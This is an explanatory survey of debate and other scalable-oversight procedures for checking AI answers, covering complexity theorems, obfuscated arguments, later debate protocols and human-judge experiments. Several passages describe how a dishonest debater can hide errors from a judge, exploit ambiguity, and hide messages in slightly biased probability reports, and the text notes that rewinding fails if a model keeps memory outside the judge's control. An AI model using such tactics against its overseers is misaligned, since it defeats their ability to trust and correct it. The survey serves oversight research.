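Debate under these rules can't verify answers to problems beyond PSPACE. As Barnes and colleagues explain, a transcript can be no longer than the judge can read, and a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could find the winner by searching through every possible debate. They also proposed a rule that raises this limit by letting a debater question earlier copies of its opponent.

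### Settling a dispute by halves

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, claims nine and Bob claims eight. Alice has to support her total by splitting the range in two and giving a count for each half. If she claims five primes up to 10, she has to claim four from 11 to 20, or the judge will see that her counts don't add up to nine. The claim about 11 to 20 is true (11, 13, 17 and 19), so Bob disputes the other one and says there are only four primes up to 10.

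Alice now has to split the numbers up to 10. She claims three primes up to 5, which is true, and two from 6 to 10. Bob replies that there is only one from 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds that only 7 is prime, and declares Bob the winner.

Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would still have had a false count to challenge at each split. If a total is wrong and the counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts is wrong too. If Alice had given the correct total, she could have defended it with correct counts at every step.

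Debate reduces the judge's work much more for larger ranges. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, the dispute takes about 100 rounds. The judge does some addition in each round and tests whether one number is prime at the end, which a polynomial-time program can do. Irving and colleagues point out that the best known method for finding the exact count directly takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the range, or about a million billion in this case.

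Halving also works for any long computation whose steps the judge can check one at a time. Suppose a program runs for 2ⁿ steps and Alice lies about the result. She has to say what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. Since the starting point is right and the result is wrong, at least one half of her account must contain a false step, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then says what the memory contained midway through that half, and they continue in this way. After n rounds one step is left, which the judge can check against the program's rules. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need more than 36 years for 2⁶⁰ steps, but a debate about the result would take 60 rounds.

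This also explains why every problem in PSPACE can become a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) sketch the argument in *Debate is efficient with your time*. If the computer's place in the program counts as part of its memory, a memory of m bits can hold only 2ᵐ different contents. A program that returned to the same contents would repeat itself forever, so any program that finishes takes fewer than 2ᵐ steps. About m rounds are therefore enough to find a false step. In each round, Alice claims that a suitable midpoint exists, and Bob chooses one of the halves to test. Alice's claim is true only if it holds for both halves.

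The method has two restrictions that matter outside mathematics. First, Alice must be able to describe the contents of the memory in full. If they are too large for the judge to read, she can describe them vaguely and change her meaning later. Second, the computation must not depend on chance. If a simulated economy receives a small random shock at every step, Alice could choose shocks that are each plausible but together lead to an almost impossible outcome, and Bob would have no single false step to point to. The debaters can avoid this by fixing all the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues think practical debaters probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game.

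### Asking every question or following one path

In 2018, researchers proposed two other procedures that break a large judgement into smaller ones. Comparing them with debate shows what the opponent contributes.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person could have answered alone. The person can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. For example, someone comparing two designs for a city's public transport might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, then split the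 question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person also has to decide how much each consideration should count.

Christiano and colleagues tested this procedure on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model received a rule for rearranging 64 objects and had to find where an object would end up after many repetitions. Much as in the debates above, the problem can be split in two, first finding where the object is after half the repetitions and then starting from there to do the other half. Amplification needs an answer for both halves, but debaters pursue only the one they dispute.

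Depending on the puzzle, the model needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine the answers, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question, which is acceptable if correct answers are hard to get. However, a fixed program did the splitting instead of a person, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split real questions well. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and expect real tasks to need many more demonstrations. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because each answer depends on several correct answers from the level below.

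*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, in which a person judges finished work instead of assembling answers, with help from models she has already trained on easier tasks. In the paper's example, a model writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the person far too long, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, and she uses their reports to score the novel. She doesn't need to know how to write a novel, but she needs a complete list of what to check. If nobody checks whether the characters develop, the writing model isn't rewarded for developing them.

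The proposal suggests that one model could draw up the list and another could look for omissions. It leaves open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the model it helps to judge. The assistants reduce the person's share of the work, but somebody has to train them at every level and pay to run them.

In theory, these procedures can verify about as much as debate can. Computer scientists can define PSPACE either by games of polynomial length or by questions that split to a polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues expect debate and amplification to be similarly powerful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes a similar comparison, in which each extra level of assistants adds another quantifier ("there exists" or "for all").

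In practice, amplification and debate differ in how much of the tree of questions somebody has to work through. Barnes told Filan that amplification imitates all the parts of the tree, while a debate takes one path down it until it reaches something a person can check. If every question splits in two at each of ten levels, there are 1,024 questions at the bottom, and a debate reaches only one. She added that this makes debate much easier to try out with people. To imitate a tree of 30 questions in which nobody sees the whole problem, an experimenter needs 30 people, but a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

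One path can stand for the whole tree because Bob chooses where it goes. If he knows of a flaw anywhere, he will steer towards it, so if the path ends at a sound claim, the rest of Alice's argument is probably sound too. In amplification, the person has to come up with the question that would expose a mistake, and she may not know enough to do so. Amplification also needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to find the best of the 1,000 destinations, while a debate needs a single exchange. Irving and colleagues note that amplification would lose this disadvantage if developers trained the question-asking model to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make amplification a kind of debate.

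Following a single path through an argument works best when one flaw is enough to refute it. It works less well when the conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, as a forecast of how many people will use a new tram line does. In that case, Alice can summarise how she weighed the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues are confident that this works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the counts of primes do, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

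### What the theorem assumes

Bob wins the debate about primes because he knows the true count in every interval. For the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, he would still need only about 200 rounds, but no existing computer could find the counts by the method that Irving and colleagues cite. Without those counts, he might be sure that Alice's total was wrong but not know which half of the range to dispute. Barnes and colleagues call the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power clearly unrealistic. When they dropped it, they found that a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument, which is so long that neither side can locate its error.

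The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on a small step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the first line she thinks is wrong, and she can't change her mind later, so the dispute narrows to one inference. The judge may be able to see that a conclusion about "free functors" follows from three agreed premises without knowing what a free functor is. But Irving and colleagues admit that people may be bad at checking statements full of words they don't understand. Even a judge who is right about 99 per cent of such inferences may not be good enough, because a dishonest debater can build its argument around the other 1 per cent.

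The judge in the theorem also differs from any human judge, because it can be whatever program suits the problem. A program that tests for primes is easy to write, but nobody can write one that decides whether a transport plan is fair. Later theoretical work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), therefore treats human judgement as something a procedure can consult but not compute, and aims for procedures that rarely consult it.

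Finally, both sides have to play as well as possible, and training may not achieve this. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to perfect would also be honest, apart from missing the occasional argument, but they concede that their case for this is far from solid. They also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves became extremely strong, which is encouraging, but Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees the same for debate.

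The theorem still shows that, in at least one precise setting, a judge can get reliable verdicts on problems much harder than those she can solve or check herself. It doesn't show that anyone could run such a debate in practice, because it sets no limit on the debaters' computation, and a polynomial number of statements may be far too many for a person to read. A program that uses a million bits of memory (125 kilobytes) could in the worst case need a debate of about a million rounds, with up to a million bits in each description of the memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since shown that a judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, but their debaters also have unlimited computing power.

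## What debate can verify when time and human judgements are limited

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a goal closer to what a developer needs. If a model can find the correct answer to a question efficiently, the procedure should favour that answer, using a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation by the model. They concluded that debate did not reach this goal in general, even with their improved rules. Theorists have since proved that debate can reach it for some kinds of argument.

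### Errors that neither debater can find

The obstacle was the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring competition. A computer can quickly confirm that the number is not prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time.

Bob, the honest debater, says that the number RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. He gives the result of a quick test and a proof that the test works. Alice denies that RSA-2048 has such factors. She picks a number X and makes two statements: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above X. At least one of these is false, but if Bob could reliably say which, he could find the factors. Alice can then split each range again. After 20 rounds of splitting there are about a million ranges, and only one or two contain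 a factor, so Alice's statement about whichever range Bob disputes is almost certainly true.

The judge can't rule against Alice just because Bob says her proof must contain an error somewhere, since Alice can say the same about his. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so Alice's failure to find one would count against her. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about dishonest arguments that resemble honest ones. They had constructed such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

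One recipe for a dishonest debater starts with the answer she has to defend. She looks for a supporting statement that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The statement should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that it is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything.

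A version in formal logic shows how well this hides the error. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe, and neither debater knows whether an even number of people crossed it last year. She claims that the number was even, and that if it was even, the bridge is safe. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if the number was odd and the second if it was even, but Bob doesn't know which. Alice can split each claim again with a new unknown fact, which leaves one false claim among four, then one among eight, and after 20 rounds one among about a million. Alice would fool nobody with claims about pedestrians, but she can hide the error in the same way with statements that are relevant to the subject.

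In the discussion of *Debate update*, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

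This result greatly reduced what Barnes and Christiano thought debate could verify. If debaters had unlimited computation, debate could cover PSPACE, and their rule for questioning copies of a debater extended this to NEXP, an even larger class. They concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers in MA. This is the class of problems where a yes answer has a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time, using random choices and with a small chance of error. Roughly, the honest debater has to be able to write out the whole argument. But people can know an answer without being able to do that, as with the question about slinky springs.

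### When random checks are enough

If neither debater can say where the error is, the judge can only check steps at random. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps gives her a 0.01 per cent chance of finding the error. She would have to check 990,000 to have a 99 per cent chance.

Random checks are much more likely to succeed if the argument is robust, meaning that a few errors cannot make its conclusion false. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 1 per cent of the steps are wrong. If it is false, 100 random checks have at least a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of finding an error, or about 63 per cent, and 459 checks raise this to 99 per cent. These figures hardly depend on the length of the argument.

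Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough or robust enough for random checking to work. Most of the later theorems either keep the argument small enough for the debaters, though not the judge, to check in full, or require it to be robust.

### Arguments that debaters can write out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first approach. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

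They treat human judgement as what computer scientists call an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be opened to see how it works. When the judge consults the oracle, a person answers. A debater instead predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training, so its queries take no human time.

Existing methods called interactive proofs let a powerful but untrusted machine, the prover, convince a much weaker machine that a computation is correct. They typically translate the computation into algebra, so that a single error spreads and a few random tests can detect it. This translation requires the program's code, which nobody has for human judgement, and the main theorems about these proofs are false for computations that consult an arbitrary black box. Debate avoids this problem by adding a competing prover, which can repeat the computation, predict the human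 answers and point to a wrong step.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If each step takes a minute to check, one person would need about eight working years to check a million, but the judge in the debate checks only one. For a computation of T steps, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, which is not much more than doing the computation once, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

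Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails under these rules. A person can't directly check the statement that a range contains no prime factor, so Alice would have to write out the divisions that support it. Checking every possible factor could take about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which no computer could carry out.

The same rule restricts honest debaters. The theorem covers only arguments that a careful person could check step by step with enough time, and the debaters have to write down every step. If a model recognises a bad investment because it has seen thousands of similar ones, the theorem doesn't apply unless the model can turn that experience into such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some procedure could cover computations that can't be written out at a manageable length.

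Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone who can check every step doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for errors. Doubly-efficient debate also requires enough computation to check the whole argument, but during training a person settles each dispute. After training, the procedure uses no human judgements, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

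### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the black box to answer at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice may exclude a study for clearly flawed methods and claim that 75 per cent of people would agree. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent.

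The new rules also prevent a dishonest debater from choosing random outcomes that suit their case, which was possible under the 2018 rules. Whenever the computation needs a random number, Alice and Bob each supply one. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so neither can control the result.

This version requires that small changes in human opinion have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability that a human answers yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the whole computation returns yes must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to K². If K is small and fixed, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and the procedure saves no human judgements.

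A constant number of human judgements can still be very large, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that collecting them is practical. Under the published rules, even with K equal to 1, the judge needs about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step, because she has to detect a difference of a sixth of a percentage point in how often people say yes. The constants in proofs of this kind are usually chosen for convenience, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce this one.

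The guarantee for a single debate is also modest. Alice can win at least 60 per cent of the time if her claim is true, but Bob can hold her to at most 40 per cent if it is false. The judge has to repeat the debate to reach a reliable verdict. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates reduces the judge's error rate to about 2 per cent, but requires more human judgements.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how few bits of the transcript the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, she needs at most log s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she needs at least on the order of log n. But reading those 33 bits may require a judgement that takes a person all day. The result also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscation, because it again assumes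 unlimited debaters.

### Estimates instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to arguments too large to write out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process with the chosen claim until they reach a statement the judge can settle. The debaters receive rewards in every round.

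With this change, Bob no longer has to find the error. If one of Alice's 100 claims is false, he can give each claim a probability of 99 per cent. Alice would like to contest the estimate that is badly wrong, but she doesn't know which one it is either. Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that a debater with Alice's computing power cannot find and exploit their mistakes.

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her claims are true and he again gives each a probability of 99 per cent. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to contest. But if her conclusion needs all 100 claims to be true and the claims are independent, his estimates imply only a 37 per cent chance that she is right.

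The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that slight errors about the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. Bob can then reject a true conclusion only if he is substantially wrong about some of those claims, and Alice can contest one of his wrong estimates.

Under this assumption, the procedure is complete, meaning that if a claim is true and has a stable argument that Alice can find, she can win by being honest. It is also sound in the limited sense that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that beats it with about as much computing power as she has. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's, which makes training harder. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them.

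This answers Barnes and Christiano only to the extent that important arguments are stable. In 2020 they had already made an exception for robust arguments, but they believed that many important decisions have no argument "small or robust enough to verify in this way". If they were right, the new procedure leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction on the grounds that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on vague human judgements throughout and fails if one of them is wrong.

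That is a good reply for questions such as whether a drug works, where the evidence comes from many trials and no single trial should decide the answer. It is less convincing for a security review. A program is free of backdoors only if every part is, so one mistaken judgement can reverse the conclusion. Reviewers can't replace that argument with a more stable one just because it would be easier to verify.

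### Measuring how sensitive an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, covers the same stable arguments with simpler rules and stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they continue with that one.

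Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones Alice is wrong about, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than a quarter, of finding one. If Alice had said that only 50 papers were sound and supported the claim, a single error could have changed the result, and Bob would have rejected her argument as too sensitive.

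The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each of the smaller claims a weight, and the weights in any set of claims must add up to at least 1 if changing Alice's answers to that set would reverse the conclusion. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule. Bob then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

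In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, ρ is 50. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, so random selection offers no real advantage over checking everything.

If the argument has d levels and sensitivity ρ, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, that chance could be as low as 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 repetitions would raise it to 99 per cent. Each repetition can end with a human judgement, but checking every bottom-level statement in the full argument would take far more, about 9.5 billion if each claim splits into 99. If a developer could run only one debate per question, a dishonest Alice might win 1,023 times out of 1,024.

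These rules improve on prover-estimator debate because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and because the guarantee holds for every question separately. Bob only has to understand how the smaller claims affect the conclusion. Alice's task is harder because she must be able to answer every smaller question she introduces. A model cannot use this method if it can answer the original question by intuition but cannot answer the questions that would justify its answer.

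The paper also proves a lower bound on how often Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and the questions at the bottom are all different, the number of consultations must be proportional to ρᵈ, even if Bob is honest and they can both see the whole tree. Bob could make many of these consultations himself by predicting people's answers, so the bound doesn't require real people to answer them all. But it supports Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about sensitive arguments, because no set of rules can avoid this many consultations if human judgement remains a black box and the argument has no other useful structure.

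### Replacing the opponent

Debate also needs two models with similar abilities, at least one of which argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines what a judge can verify with a single untrusted prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that a judge with one such prover can't efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being correct, the judge would have to check them all.

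Chen and colleagues therefore assume that changing up to a small fraction ε of the black box's answers doesn't change the result. The prover lists the answers it says people would give, then uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that its conclusion follows from the list. This is possible because the list has replaced the black box. The judge then checks a random sample of the answers with real people. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong, so a sample of size proportional to 1/ε will probably include a wrong answer.

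The procedure becomes more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues then make the prover commit to its list at the start. Their most efficient version for these cases needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, but protects only against provers with limited computing power. They also show that one consultation is enough if the black box is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in this form, but there is no evidence that human judgement can.

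Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes, but does less against a dishonest prover. If a conclusion depends on a million questions and five people answer each one, the prover has to falsify only 3 of the 5 million answers to change one majority. Robustness also fits their own example poorly. They want to verify a long legal contract, but an argument that every passage is correct isn't robust. The example comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who used it in their work on doubly-efficient debate because a single misplaced comma can cost millions.

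In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the single-prover approach more efficient by using the judge's control over the computer that runs the model. The judge can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. Under the same robustness assumption, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements, and the prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the original computation. A cheating prover succeeds at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has, and repetition reduces this further. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

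Guan and colleagues tested the method with a small image classifier in place of human judgement. For computations with up to 67 million calls to the classifier, the judge typically made about 76 calls, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. Once a computation needed about seven million calls, judging it took less time than running it in full. About 76 checks can give that much certainty only if a false result requires about 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong, and most arguments are probably far less robust than that.

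### Mistakes by the judge

Most of these theorems treat human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who may make mistakes while questioning a single model. She accepts the model's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it if any check fails. More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim, but each one gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

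If a false claim has at least a 50 per cent chance of failing each check, seven checks reduce the risk of accepting it to less than 1 per cent. A person who does each check correctly 99 per cent of the time will accept a true claim about 93 per cent of the time. For the robust argument with errors in 1 per cent of its steps, it takes 459 checks to reduce the risk to 1 per cent, and the same person would complete that many without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time.

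The judge could tolerate a few failed checks, but she would then have to tell true arguments from false ones by how often they fail. A true argument seems to fail about 1 per cent of checks because of her mistakes, while a false one fails about 2 per cent. Telling them apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way takes about 1,500 checks. Splitting an argument into small steps therefore helps only if people judge the small steps much more reliably than the whole.

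Mistaken verdicts do further damage when models have to learn from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the debaters don't know how the judge decides. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never whether it was correct. The paper defines a number d, the debate learning dimension. If the judge makes no mistakes and the debaters cooperate and make no random choices, d is the lowest limit they can guarantee on the number of wrong answers they give while learning.

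If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems any debaters will make mistakes in proportion to k times the dimension d. For example, if d is 20 and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates, the debaters could make on the order of 2,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the model sees correct answers except for the corrupted ones, the number would be closer to 100. Cooperating debaters who make random choices can always keep the expected number of mistakes below 16kd.

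Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with at most one mistake, while opposed debaters may be wrong half the time indefinitely, even though both use strategies that are optimal for the worst case. The example is artificial and doesn't show that cooperation works better for realistic questions. It also assumes that the debaters want to find the right answer together, which a developer using debate can't take for granted. But it does show that training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists.

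### Correct verdicts with something extra

A debater can also pursue a second aim without losing the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this honestly while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about.

Holland and colleagues analyse this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports probabilities. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so she can make every report slightly too high to signal one hidden message and slightly too low to signal another. If the changes are small enough, she wins almost as often as with honest estimates. The information she reveals grows with the number of steps and the square of the change, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the message.

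This proves that a debater can send extra information even when the verdict is correct. It doesn't prove that the judge would notice the information or form a false belief because of it, though Holland and colleagues are concerned that selected true evidence could manipulate people. They propose letting Bob also object when Alice's reports are consistently too high or too low over many steps. This catches smaller changes, but the judge has to check more steps, and it blocks only this way of sending a message.

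The main results for debaters and provers with limited computing power differ in what they require from people, models and arguments:

| Result | Human judgements needed | Debater or prover computation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A fixed number, or proportional to K² if people's answers vary | Slightly more than writing out the whole argument; K² times as much if answers vary | A person could check every written step, and the debaters can predict human answers |
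| Prover-estimator debate, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | The judge settles the statement at the end of the path | Similar for both debaters | Small errors about the smaller claims don't change the conclusion |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | One per debate, with on the order of ρᵈ log n debates for a reliable verdict | Alice must answer every smaller question she introduces | Sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels |
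| Single prover with rewinding, by Guan and colleagues | On the order of 1/ε | Proportional to the original computation | The result survives a fraction ε of wrong answers, and the model keeps no memory outside the judge's control |

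## Experiments with human judges

Most of the theorems assume that once a debate has narrowed a dispute to a small question, a person can answer that question correctly. Experiments can test whether people can do this while someone is trying to mislead them. The results so far are mixed, and they depend a good deal on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

For their 2019 debates, Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles on subjects from mechanics to relativity. They need little calculation but a careful grasp of unfamiliar concepts. Two people who understood a puzzle well debated it, one arguing honestly for the correct answer and the other arguing for a clearly worse one. A judge who didn't know the physics then chose between the two answers, under the team's ten-minute limit and 90 per cent target.

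Suitable puzzles were hard to find. A puzzle had to be too hard for smart, attentive people to solve alone, it needed one clearly correct answer, and no single argument could end the debate at once. Several promising puzzles turned out to lack a clearly correct answer. While inventing dishonest arguments, the team noticed that these puzzles left something unspecified and that there was a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer.

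At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. When the honest debater tried to focus on the flaw in the other side's argument, the dishonest debater often refused to discuss it. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question of their own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In many debates, each side ended up repeating slightly different versions of its best point.

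To fix this, the team wrote rules that made the debate narrow. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, and the opponent can object to any of them. The first debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

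A dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking a puzzle down in the wrong way and then making only true statements within that breakdown. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this account seemed to do worse than one who presented their own. The new rules therefore had both debaters present their arguments at the same time and then attack each other's, which also removed any advantage from speaking first or last.

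The judges also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. They could therefore accept anything both sides agreed on and rule against a debater as soon as they caught a lie, which is easier than weighing two complete cases. The assumption was true in these experiments because the team assigned the roles, but two AI systems in training might both be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not harm the incentives as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy, but they had not worked out how it would affect training in practice.

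### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Under the stricter rules, a dishonest debater could exploit vague language, because each argument was limited to 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept exactly.

Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble is floating in a full tub, and Alice, the dishonest debater, says the tub will overflow when the air escapes. She argues that the iceberg will sink lower, so its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) will increase. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. If her opponent, Bob, says the displacement doesn't increase, Alice replies that she meant the ice alone, and if he says the water won't spill, she replies that she meant the ice and air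 together.

Bob can try to explain the trick, but the explanation takes up much of his space and is hard for a judge to follow. In practice, this approach didn't work reliably. The judge can't penalize vagueness either, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be vague.

Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination. Bob may put a question to a copy of Alice as she was at an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of her argument he is going to attack, so it can't pick the meaning that will suit her later. He asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air:

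- If the copy says that it means only the ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
- If it says that the air is included, Bob points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink at all.
- If it refuses to answer, he can show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues only hope that this is enough.

Bob can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes, so he can also expose a contradiction between the copies' answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time.

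This rule extends perfectly played debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where the proof of a yes answer can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Alice has to fix the whole proof in advance because any copy of her might have to answer a question about any line, although the judge reads only a few.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team needed a substitute. Under one version of the rules, a debater who sees the opponent change the meaning of a term can rewind the debate and make them commit to one meaning, which works only if both debaters act in good faith. Under another version, which the team had not tried, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, each have a partner who leaves the room. Bob later asks a question that both Alice and her partner answer, but her partner knows only the earlier part of the debate. If Bob's partner can tell which answer came from Alice's partner, Bob's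 side wins, because Alice has probably changed her story.

Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but it didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they encountered later. The debate rules still had so many easily found failures that the team tested them mostly on its own members and had not yet begun the planned attempts by outsiders to break them. The team's account is therefore much better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often the final rules succeed.

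A narrow dispute may not always be easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Removing a step from its context can make it hard to judge, as with Alice's iceberg.

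### People with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues tested a much simpler procedure than debate. They let people chat with an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but had only five minutes per question. All ten also answered a separate set of questions without the assistant.

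| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| Person with assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with assistant, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

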